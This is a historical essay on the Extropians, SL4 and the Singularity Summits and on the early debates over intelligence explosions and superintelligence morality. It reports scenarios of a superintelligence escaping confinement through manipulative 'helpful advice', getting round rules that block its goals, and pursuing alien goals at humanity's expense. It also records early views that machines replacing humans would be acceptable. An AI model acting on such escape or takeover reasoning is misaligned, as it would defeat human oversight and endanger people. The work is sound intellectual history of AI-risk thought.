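# The Extropians, SL4 and the Singularity Summits: how AI optimists and AI worriers began together and separated

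## What the three circles were and what their members believed in common

The Extropians list, SL4 and the Singularity Summits were three overlapping circles of people who, between 1991 and 2012, thought that machines far more intelligent than humans might really arrive, perhaps in their own lifetimes. The Extropians and the members of SL4 talked by email, and the Summits were public conferences. Universities took little part. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) remarked in *The Singularity* that the discussion had mostly taken place in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute. Some members wanted such machines as soon as possible, others came to fear that they would end humanity, and a few held first one view and then the other.

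The Extropians were transhumanists, meaning they thought people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human lifespan, intelligence and body. They were the optimistic and mostly libertarian wing of that movement, centered on Max More's magazine *Extropy* and the Extropy Institute. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, though the AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out in *The Extropian Creed* that the term is philosophical, not scientific. Their email list started in 1991 and covered superintelligence alongside cryonics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), politics, ethics and other topics. About 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people survive from roughly eight years of the list, and a successor list still runs.

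SL4 grew out of impatience with the Extropians' talk. In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young, self-taught AI theorist who posted frequently, announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring superintelligence about "as fast as possible". *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) reported repeated complaints that the Extropians' list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the means to do it, and too many poor posts. Yudkowsky opened SL4 in February 2000 for advanced discussion of superintelligence. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) warned newcomers to SL4's first live chat that it was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list. The chat ran on the Extropy Institute's server, and SL4's website mentioned "considerable overlap" between the people in its chat room and those in the Extropians' room. By 2011 the list was nearly silent, and a subscriber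 proposed closing it.

The Singularity Summits brought the subject to new people. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, held one every year from 2006 to 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. An email list mostly reaches people who already care about its subject, but a conference can invite people who have been thinking about other things. Chalmers, for example, had known the ideas since he was a student, but he started working on them because he was invited to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York. His paper followed a year later.

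### The argument they shared

Most members accepted a chain of reasoning that Chalmers later set out carefully. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence is a physical process. On this view, the brain is a machine like any other organ, with parts that behave and interact according to laws. Engineers should in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a system that behaves like a person counts as AI. Philosophers have attacked every step. Roger Penrose held that no computer could do what the brain does, and John Searle that a perfect imitation might still lack a mind. Chalmers replies that if the brain exploits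 some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, people can build devices that exploit it too. He adds that an imitation without a mind would still transform the world, because its effects depend on what it does.

Inside the field, the disagreement was more about how much computing power a mind needs. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described an August 1992 workshop on this question in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), an essay better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Participants generally agreed that minds do not need biology, but they disagreed about how close hardware was to matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the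 shortfall might be a factor of ten billion.

If machines can match people, they can probably pass them. Evolution would otherwise have to have stopped, by luck, close to the upper limit of possible intelligence, which Chalmers thinks would be surprising. Sheer speed gives another route. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* has the example of a simulated brain running at a million times the normal rate, which would get through about eleven and a half days of thought every second. (The FAQ has 31 years, but that would take a speed-up of a billion.)

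The next step comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In Chalmers's version of the arithmetic, the explosion depends on each generation being able to design a successor δ times as capable as itself, where δ is greater than 1 and does not shrink. After n generations capability has grown by a factor of δⁿ, so a hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations, or about 48 if each step adds 10 per cent. But δ may well shrink. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, capability levels off about a fifth above where it started. Chalmers thinks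 diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. He is still inclined to think returns will not diminish, because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what gets designed. His example is Turing, who designed the computer when an average person would have designed nothing comparable.

People often confused this with a separate argument about speed. If computers double in speed every two years, and computers do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky had published this calculation in 1996, but in *What is the singularity?* Yudkowsky (2001) admitted that he and others had speculated about infinity only "half-seriously". Physics rules out infinite speed, though it allows speeds far above the human brain's.

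A seed AI is a program built to exploit this feedback by starting below human level and rewriting itself into something far more capable. Nobody had built one, and the nearest precedent was EURISKO, a program that improved its own methods within a narrow field. Yudkowsky noted in an early essay, *Singularity Analysis*, that EURISKO could not program new domains for itself, and he conceded that a seed AI might stall too, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". If it did not stall, the result might be a hard takeoff, an explosion so fast, over days or months, that one project could outpace the rest of the world.

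Members also agreed that such an event would decide humanity's future, a belief that could support either optimism or worry. In a 1951 passage reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought people would never have to invent anything again after that, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That is a very large proviso, and it is often left out. Chalmers and MIRI both end their quotations of the passage just before it. Vinge includes it, but complains that Good did not follow his idea to its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

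Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Others used the word for accelerating technology in general. By September 2007 the usage had drifted so far that Yudkowsky sorted it into three schools in a post on MIRI's blog (MIRI, 2007): accelerating change, an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict what happens, and the intelligence explosion. People on these lists who said they expected the Singularity could therefore mean quite different things.

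### Shock levels

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky devised for reactions to future technology. Level 0 roughly describes someone comfortable with present-day technology, level 2 includes things like galactic exploration, and level 4 is the Singularity. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gave readers a way to place themselves on the scale by finding the highest level they could face with "calm acceptance". They had probably placed themselves correctly if the levels below seemed boring and the ones above seemed flaky.

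People often mistook a high shock level for fascination with wild ideas. When a member of the Extropians list suggested that New Age believers would score high, Yudkowsky (2000), in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, answered that the scale measures what *no longer* shocks a person. He thought New Agers belonged at about minus 3, since pyramids could still impress them. He added that most people were by then using the levels in the mistaken sense, and that he should probably revise the document to suit them.

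Someone can also be comfortable with an idea without believing it. In the discussion of *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian (someone who works to bring the Singularity about) said he could talk calmly about any scenario, however wild, without thinking that it would happen. Neither comfort nor belief implies approval. A person at level 4 might regard superintelligence as the best thing that could happen or as the worst, and the name of the list fits both views.

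### Four questions the argument leaves open

Ideas about how fast the change would be varied widely. Vinge asked what the world would look like a month or two after the event, "or a day or two". Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human-level AI, and called that conservative. The speed depends largely on what has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that speeds up chip production. Training a new model takes far less time than building a factory, so an explosion that needed only better software could go much faster than one that also needed new factories. In a very fast change, or "hard takeoff", a single machine's goals might determine the whole outcome, while a slow takeoff would give people time to notice mistakes and leave rivals able to check each other.

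People who agree about speed can still disagree about whether a superintelligence would be good without anyone making it so. Chalmers traces this to an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume thought that reason serves whatever desires a mind has, which implies that a machine of any intelligence could want anything. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. MIRI argues more firmly that human motives are a tiny part of the range of possible motives, and that a machine with almost any goal would gain by taking resources, including those that keep people alive. Such a machine could harm people without malice, and Chalmers makes the same point with the example of a machine that values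 scientific progress and is neutral about human existence.

A further question was whether anyone could design the machine's goals. Vinge and Chalmers both thought it hopeless to lock the machine up instead, so safety would depend on those goals. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly; sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He also doubted that built-in rules would work, since any rules strict enough to be effective would leave the machine weaker than its unrestricted competitors. MIRI objected to rules on the grounds that a machine would find ways around any rule that blocked its goal, while a rule written into the goal would have to say exactly what people mean, which nobody knows how to do. A superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might rewire people to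 be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky nevertheless made it his life's work to design what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humanity through every round of self-improvement. Chalmers considered a *proof* of friendliness an ideal worth aiming at, but thought it optimistic to expect the first superintelligence to come with one.

It is unclear whether delaying the research in response to all this doubt would help. Vinge thought that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else built superintelligent machines first. Chalmers found the same opinion at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, because it would fear a foreign power building them. Chalmers himself advised going slowly, for instance by making the first systems averse to creating successors, so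 that people could study each generation before allowing the next. There is also a case for hurrying, because delay prolongs exposure to other dangers. Despite its warnings, MIRI lists nuclear war and engineered viruses among the existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) that a well-designed superintelligence could help to solve.

"Optimist" and "worrier" each stand for a set of answers to these questions. Optimists expect superintelligence to go well by default and want it soon, while worriers expect disaster unless somebody solves a hard problem first. But people can easily combine the answers differently. Someone who dreads nanotechnology more than AI has a reason to rush AI as a defence, which was Yudkowsky's reasoning around 2000. Someone else may expect a good outcome and still favour caution because the stakes are so high. Vinge fits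 neither label. He professed "rampant technological optimism" but thought the post-human era could turn out "pretty bad". He considered that era unstoppable if it was possible at all, and put some hope in amplifying human intelligence through networks and better interfaces.

### What survives of the record

Because people changed their answers, it matters when they wrote them down. The list archives preserve what members argued before anyone knew how things would turn out. Later memoirs rely on memory, and people forget quickly. In June 1999 Yudkowsky, one of the busiest posters on the Extropians list, thought it had begun in 1996, five years too late.

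He had an excuse, since the archive he knew started then. An older member explained that the list had once been for paying subscribers only, that they were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Nextropians*, replied in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The main sources for the Extropians' first five years are therefore their magazine and people's recollections. The surviving archive is rich, and the retrospective *A double feature on the Extropians* records its writer's constant surprise at how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. The archive's dates need some care, however, because one monthly folder from 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, holds 1,633 messages time-stamped from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some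 senders had not set their computers' clocks.

SL4's archive is in better shape. It includes a message by Greg A (2000), *washington post article*, posted on 2 April, within two months of the list's opening, and it was still growing in February 2009, when Riikonen (2009) passed on a newspaper story in *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*. The earlier Singularitarian list is less open, because Yudkowsky asked its members to treat every post as semi-confidential unless it was marked public. Most private email between the main figures is unavailable, and even the public messages may leave things out. Yudkowsky put a disclaimer beneath his signature on the April 1999 announcement: "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

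## The Extropians from 1988 to 1998: optimism as a principle, and the first dispute over speed

Max More, then called Max O'Connor, grew up in Bristol in the 1970s. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, he called it "a miserable decade" and recalled that everyone thought the world was going to end (McClellan, 1995). He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor, and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He chose his new surname to remind himself always to improve, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), a history by a transhumanist who wanted the movement to be less libertarian.

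In Los Angeles, More teamed up with Tom Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as Tom Morrow. They published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, lists 17 issues up to 1996. More then moved the magazine to the web. The two men also founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Hughes and in 1990 according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

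It is unclear how many people the Extropians reached. *The Extropian Creed* says the magazine had several thousand subscribers by 1997. But McClellan counted only about 360 paid-up members in March 1995 and another 500 people on the email list, and More admitted that the Institute, an office upstairs in his apartment, was just scraping by. Many readers may never have joined. AI was only one of the attractions. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) offered new members information on machine intelligence, life extension, smart drugs, artificial wombs, electronic money and how to abolish income tax.

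Perry Metzger started the email list in 1991. By 2001 newer members had forgotten this, and *Diminishing degrees of separation* describes coming across the evidence in a search of old messages. More (2001) confirmed it in a reply, adding that Metzger had once posted incredibly often and then gone "cold turkey". Metzger returned to the argument about AI in 2024. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), other members included the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

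Traffic on the list varied widely. The surviving archive averages about 45 messages a day, but NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on a weekly count of 24 messages from 21 people, along with a joke that the list had become quieter since a member called Tim left. In a poll of members from early 2002, cited by Hughes, more than 80 per cent were men, more than half were under 30, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists of some kind.

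Members could also meet at the Extro conferences. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* records the programmes. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the main speech, "The Age of Robots", at the first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, spoke in 1995 on Freud as the first good AI theorist. In 1997 Drexler spoke on "How to be Cautious and Conservative", and Minsky and Hanson sat on a panel called "Continuity or Singularity?". Hanson wrote about the same question a year later.

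### Optimism and spontaneous order

Max More set out what the Extropians had in common in the *Extropian Principles*, which he revised every few years. The 1995 version had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, spontaneous order, dynamic optimism and intelligent technology. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) expanded the list to seven. He said the principles were shared attitudes and did not commit anyone to particular technologies or conclusions.

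More used "dynamic optimism", which he renamed "practical optimism" in 1998, to mean a way of acting rather than a forecast. He wanted members to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, look for solutions, and get to work. His optimists expected a better future because they intended to build it, and he contrasted this with waiting in the faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials would put things right.

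By this standard, a good Extropian could see a danger in AI and work to remove it, but concluding that the danger had no solution and that AI should not be built was the "gloom, defeatism, and negativism" that More told members to dismiss. He also wanted them to spread their optimism to others, which cannot have encouraged them to share pessimistic conclusions. But he asked them to welcome criticism of their beliefs, and the first Extro conference had a panel on warding off dogma.

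Spontaneous order is order that nobody designs, as in a market or an ecosystem. More took the political argument largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to run it. Experts who try will also silence the dissent that might correct them.

The same reasoning makes central control of technology suspect, because no regulator knows enough to decide which inventions are safe. In 1995 More wrote that Extropians would "vigorously resist" anyone who used the state to impose such judgments on people experimenting on themselves. In both versions he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he left the caution to individuals and voluntary groups.

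This works well enough for an untested drug that one person chooses to take, but a superintelligence might endanger everybody, including people who had never heard of it. More's usual remedy for harm to others was property rights. He told McClellan that if somebody owned the air and the oceans, polluters would have to pay to use them. It is hard to see how property rights could provide a similar remedy for a machine that could end the human race, and the *Principles* have no separate rule for that case.

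### Moravec's rocket

Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that machines would take over from the human race, and he did not mind. In *Mind Children* (1988) he plotted the growth of computing power against an estimate of the brain's. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* summarises his conclusion that machines would match and surpass human intellect by 2040. The book's title reflects his view that the machines would be humanity's descendants.

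In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec what this would mean for society and the economy. Moravec called the question largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that only what was left over mattered in the long run. Moravec replied "But I would" when Dery said that he would not equate failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society.

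The Extropians treated Moravec as a hero. More reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue of the magazine and later put it among the first ten books on his reading list. The conference speech came a year after the exchange with Dery, and Hughes describes Moravec as a member of the Institute's board. More (1996), in *Moravec interview in Rage*, was still recommending him to the list's Moravec enthusiasts. Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, found the exchange with Dery disturbing, though he granted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Goertzel could not reconcile the exchange with More's promise that the superior beings of the future would be benevolent, and he thought this contradiction was both the movement's core weakness and a source of its energy.

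Goertzel was writing in 2000, from the edge of the group. If few members shared his unease, it may be because they expected to become part of whatever replaced humans. More wrote that people would eventually integrate intelligent technology "into ourselves". McClellan met a member who was choosing the bodies he would use after uploading his mind to a computer. Moravec's book held out the same hope, with minds copied as software and sent at the speed of light to mechanical bodies on other planets.

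### The symposium on Vinge's Singularity

In August 1998 Hanson, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, invited the whole list to a two-week debate. He had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's idea, and 13 had sent them. Vinge would answer, and in September anyone could join in. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explained that conversations on the subject usually ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. (When Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished the symposium, they included eight contributors. Yudkowsky was not one of them.)

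Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for at least three different things. The first was "verticality", a point at which technological progress becomes extremely fast. The second was "superintelligence", the creation of minds beyond the human level, and the third was "unpredictability", a point beyond which nobody can foresee much. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but they do not have to occur together. Bostrom asked what people should conclude if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the results were still foreseeable. They could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it.

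Most contributors were willing to grant that superintelligence would arrive sooner or later. They were most skeptical of the claim that what followed would be unpredictable. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds in general. He thought the future would be harder to predict the further ahead one looked, as it always has been, but saw no point beyond which prediction became impossible. Finney argued that even a butterfly, which knows nothing of human society, correctly predicts that large animals are best avoided, so people might also get a few simple things right about their successors.

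The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction can be useful without being certain, if it shows that some futures are more likely than others. He pointed out that physics already rules some out, such as those with signals faster than light. Bostrom objected that anyone who really believed the Singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Vinge retreated to the weaker claim that posthuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson accepted this in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* and turned to speed, which he now considered the central issue.

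### The economic case against a sudden jump

Hanson thought that many people had a misleading picture of an engineer repeatedly making itself 1 per cent smarter, with each gain in intelligence speeding up every mental task in proportion. If each improvement is equally hard, each round takes 1/1.01 of the time of the one before. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months, and intelligence becomes infinite in about eight and a half years.

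But engineers make the easy improvements first. If each round is 2 per cent harder than the last, the nth later round takes (1.02/1.01)ⁿ months, so the rounds grow longer and intelligence rises by roughly the same amount every year. (Hanson gave only the 1 per cent figure; the others illustrate how much the result depends on the assumed difficulty.) He thought the historical record looked like this second case. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and further schooling brings smaller gains. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate for a century. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because they had become harder to design.

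Hanson's other argument was that faster or cleverer thinking does not by itself make the world's output grow faster every year. It makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once. He conceded that a larger economy may grow faster, but said this effect had been at work for millennia and was already part of the historical trend.

More attacked two assumptions. He was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would quickly make itself much more intelligent. He thought it would be easy to speed up such an AI, but even a fast thinker would have to wait for the results of experiments. He also argued that human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not yet raised anybody's intelligence to a new level. Enormous improvements, he thought, might take "years or decades or even centuries".

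He was even more doubtful that a superintelligence, once it existed, would transform the world in days or weeks. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to do anything, he argued, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show. More made an exception for a world in which advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. Otherwise he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". In the 1995 *Principles* he had mentioned the Singularity as something "some of us" foresaw, but he cut that sentence from the 1998 version.

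This is close to Hayek's argument about planners. If no committee of experts can run an economy, because the knowledge is scattered among millions of people, then one very clever machine may not be able to either. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, similarly argued that advanced technology needs specialists in so many fields that a group able to keep developing it alone would probably have to be at least as large as a small nation. He also doubted that any invention would give its first owner unlimited power, since even nuclear weapons had not done that for the United States.

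Alexander Chislenko, a computer scientist, questioned whether more computing power would bring intelligence at all. He argued that if people could already model the mind of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

### The replies

Vinge answered that computers can run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting speed-up might well look vertical to humans. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He also pointed out that progress had accelerated rather little over the past century, even though computers had become enormously faster.

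Finney suggested that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to matter, but that at current rates they would supply most of it within a few decades. If they could also use that power as well as people do, problem-solving might increase thousands, then millions of times. Hanson worked out that even if computers dominated the economy and kept growing at their present rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be astonishing by historical standards, but perhaps not what Vinge had in mind.

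John Clark, another list member, asked what would happen if the rate of discovery rose astronomically. He pointed out that an AI could build whatever it learned directly into its own design, which biological evolution cannot do. Hanson agreed that this would make things faster, "all else equal", but asked how much faster, and whether all else would be equal.

Yudkowsky argued for the most extreme version, writing in his comment that a seed AI might get through the final stage of self-improvement in a fraction of a second. When Hanson described him as almost the only person defending a sharp break, Yudkowsky named Moravec and Drexler as allies. Hanson asked in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis. Yudkowsky also did not think that Vinge's opinions mattered much, because Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than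 invented it, and facts about Earth were easier to learn than facts about Vinge.

By then Hanson had given up on his plan. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand. He considered the rest speculation, though he was willing to place bets. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff spread across many small networked devices, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. "O.K. Uncle," Hanson wrote. He said he had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, but "singularity" apparently just meant that big changes would come with superhumans.

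The sceptics had more evidence, but it came from the history of human progress, which could not show how fast a designer that could rewrite itself would improve. Schooling and design software help a brain without redesigning it, and nobody in 1998 could point to a designer that had rewritten itself extensively. The believers had even less evidence, because their reasons to expect faster progress did not show that it would take days instead of decades. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same question in 2008.

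### Park benches

Bostrom made his most consequential remark in passing, while arguing that people could predict a good deal about life after the Singularity. He said that a superintelligence would have enormous power to make the world fit its values, and that those values would come from its creators. Anyone who wanted to know the future should therefore ask who would build the superintelligence and what they wanted.

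Bostrom's argument required the machine to keep the goals it was given. Many people assumed that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose something worthier, but Bostrom answered that this was at most a fact about human psychology, which a machine need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Such a machine could be brilliant at physics, engineering and strategy, and use those abilities only to make benches. Bostrom was siding with Hume in the old dispute about reason and desire.

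He did not offer this as a warning. He added that the only implausible thing about the bench-maker was that anybody would choose to build it. A machine might end up with unintended values by accident, but that would take "a serious mistake". This passage already contains almost all of the later case for worry, except the belief that the mistake would be easy to make.

### How much fear there was

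Vinge opened his 1993 essay by announcing the end of the human era and asking whether it could be avoided. In 1998, Hanson summarized the essay for his critique as a claim about speed and a claim about comprehension. Vinge also summarized it in two points. Neither summary mentioned survival. None of the 13 commentators argued that people should not build superintelligence.

Several of them did mention frightening possibilities. The novelist David Brin wondered whether people could design their successors to think of themselves as human, or would "simply become obsolete". But he also thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity needed a rapid gain in wisdom, and he called the alternative to a singularity "too awful to accept". Chislenko admitted that change beyond recognition can feel like death, and recommended that people stop thinking of themselves as fixed things.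 He also wanted safeguards, but as part of building the future he hoped for.

Yudkowsky was the bluntest. He did not know whether superintelligences improve the species that create them or "disassemble us for spare atoms". If it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them. He conceded that he might be "suicidally wrong" if morality turned out to be merely a matter of preference. Yet he still answered "Yes" when he asked himself whether the Singularity was a good thing. He feared the period before it, when the threat of war fought with nanotechnology would make nuclear annihilation "look sane", and he saw this as a reason to hurry.

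The list as a whole is harder to judge than 13 essays. Hughes, a critic writing in 2002, acknowledged that members occasionally discussed catastrophic consequences of new technologies, but wrote that they generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth the risk. Some transhumanists also put such fears into a founding document, the declaration that Bostrom and several dozen others, with More contributing, began drafting in 1998 for the new World Transhumanist Association. It says it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology to needless bans, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

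Even there, the authors thought people were more likely to benefit from new technology by embracing it than by trying to prohibit it. In 1998 a member could believe that superintelligence was centuries away or that it would take over in an afternoon, and could expect to join the machines or be discarded by them, without concluding that anyone should stop developing it. The symposium's participants had not seriously debated what a superintelligence would want, but three months later, in December 1998, members were arguing on the list about whether one would be moral.

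## From 1998 to 2000: Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence quickly, and Bostrom's objection

The argument about morality began on the Extropians list in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". Yudkowsky, who later became the leading worrier about AI, was 19 and wanted superintelligence as soon as anybody could build it. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, thought it might be right to wait.

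On 2 December 1998 a member, Paul Hughes (not the Hughes who wrote the history of the movement), asked why humanity could not take a slower path. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that as technology advances, creating a superintelligence and destroying the world both take fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. Everyone would have strong motives to cheat on an agreement to wait. He considered giving all the power to a group small enough to contain no cheaters, but thought that building the group's tools would take so many researchers that one of them would cheat. He also argued that delay would expose people to the dangers for longer without reducing their number.

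His own reason for wanting superintelligence was more abstract. He distrusted human desires, including the desire to survive, as leftovers from the lives of hunter-gatherers, and he wanted a goal that did not depend on them. On 3 December he explained how he had reached one. If nothing matters, every choice is equally good, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another. If p is the probability that something matters, and V(A) is the value of action A if it does, then the expected value of A is p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0. The ranking of the actions is the same for any p above zero, so a person can act as though something matters. Nobody knows what it is, but a superintelligence could find out and would then act on what it found, so he concluded that people should build one.

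The cancelling is sound, but the argument depends mostly on its last step, the claim that a machine that discovers what is right will also do it. Yudkowsky considered this very probable and said the reasons were too complex to give there.

### The exchange of 4 to 8 December

Bostrom replied on 4 December by attacking the premise that nobody knows what is right. He thought everyone on the mailing list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun, and could easily write down many similar truths. One of them might be that people now alive should have the chance to survive into the new world. He felt pretty sure that people ought to postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would dramatically raise everyone's chances of survival. He wanted superintelligence too, but he wanted humanity to become wiser first, through education, research and better ways of sharing information,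 and to think harder about what could go wrong.

Bostrom also expected Yudkowsky to object that the wish to survive is an accident of evolution, but he did not see why that mattered. He reasoned that "good" is a word in a human language, so it would not be surprising if its meaning had something to do with human concerns.

Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He was at least 90 per cent sure that torture was not right, but not certain that it was wrong, though he would "cheerfully shoot" the torturer. In reply to Bostrom's point about language, he imagined someone 500 years earlier defending a flat Earth on the grounds that "real" and "true" are human words. He argued that if human survival was the moral thing, superintelligences would see that and act accordingly, and if it was not, people had no right to impose it on them. He admitted that superintelligences unconstrained by morality would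 be a "REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out whether they would be unconstrained except to build one.

Yudkowsky did not care when the Singularity came, so long as it was within a thousand years or so, and he would have accepted a delay that made it more likely to happen at all. He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

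Two other messages from the same day show how far Yudkowsky would follow this argument. He told Paul Hughes that he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew this would result in human extinction, although he would never make such a decision himself. He put the probability that the Singularity was a good thing at 98 per cent, and that human awareness was a good thing at 40 per cent, assuming that anything has meaning. Hal Finney asked how anyone could pick out one objective morality from infinitely many possible moral systems, and whether such a thing existed. Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know". He hoped that there was an explanation at a level from which he and Finney would look like goldfish.

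In his next answer, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Bostrom shifted the dispute from what a superintelligence would know to what would motivate it. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but he thought this left open whether it would act on that knowledge. He therefore argued that its builders should give it strong moral drives and tie them to a moral system that put a high value on human survival.

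By 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) thought that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement" about moral knowledge, since Bostrom did not insist on certainty. But in a second message that day Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human" and argued that if the definition was slightly too rigid, people might spend trillions of years screaming, forbidden to upload their minds or even to relieve their boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death to living that way.

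He argued that mistakes in a machine's original goals would either cancel out or grow. A machine built to look for correct answers would correct its makers' errors, but one built to hold particular values might magnify them, and nobody could predict where it would end up. He gave a 1 per cent chance that such "coercions" could bring paradise where the alternative was extermination. He divided that chance by another hundred if people who enhanced their own intelligence also had to accept lasting restraints. In any case, he thought that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, although they might get run over trying to slow it down.

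This message already contains much of the later case for worry. Yudkowsky saw in 1998 that human values are very hard to write down and that a small error could be catastrophic. He concluded that nobody should write them down, because he trusted the machine to find the right values. Once he stopped believing in what he called in 2004 "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, the same difficulty became a reason for alarm.

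On 7 December Bostrom (1998) answered that a rough definition would not necessarily be disastrous, since a superintelligence could work out how people had meant their moral terms to apply. He thought the builders had to choose a moral system that valued human survival and people's gradual change into posthumans, and then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. They could add safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He proposed getting involved in the development of superintelligence early, before it sped up, and taking control of its direction.

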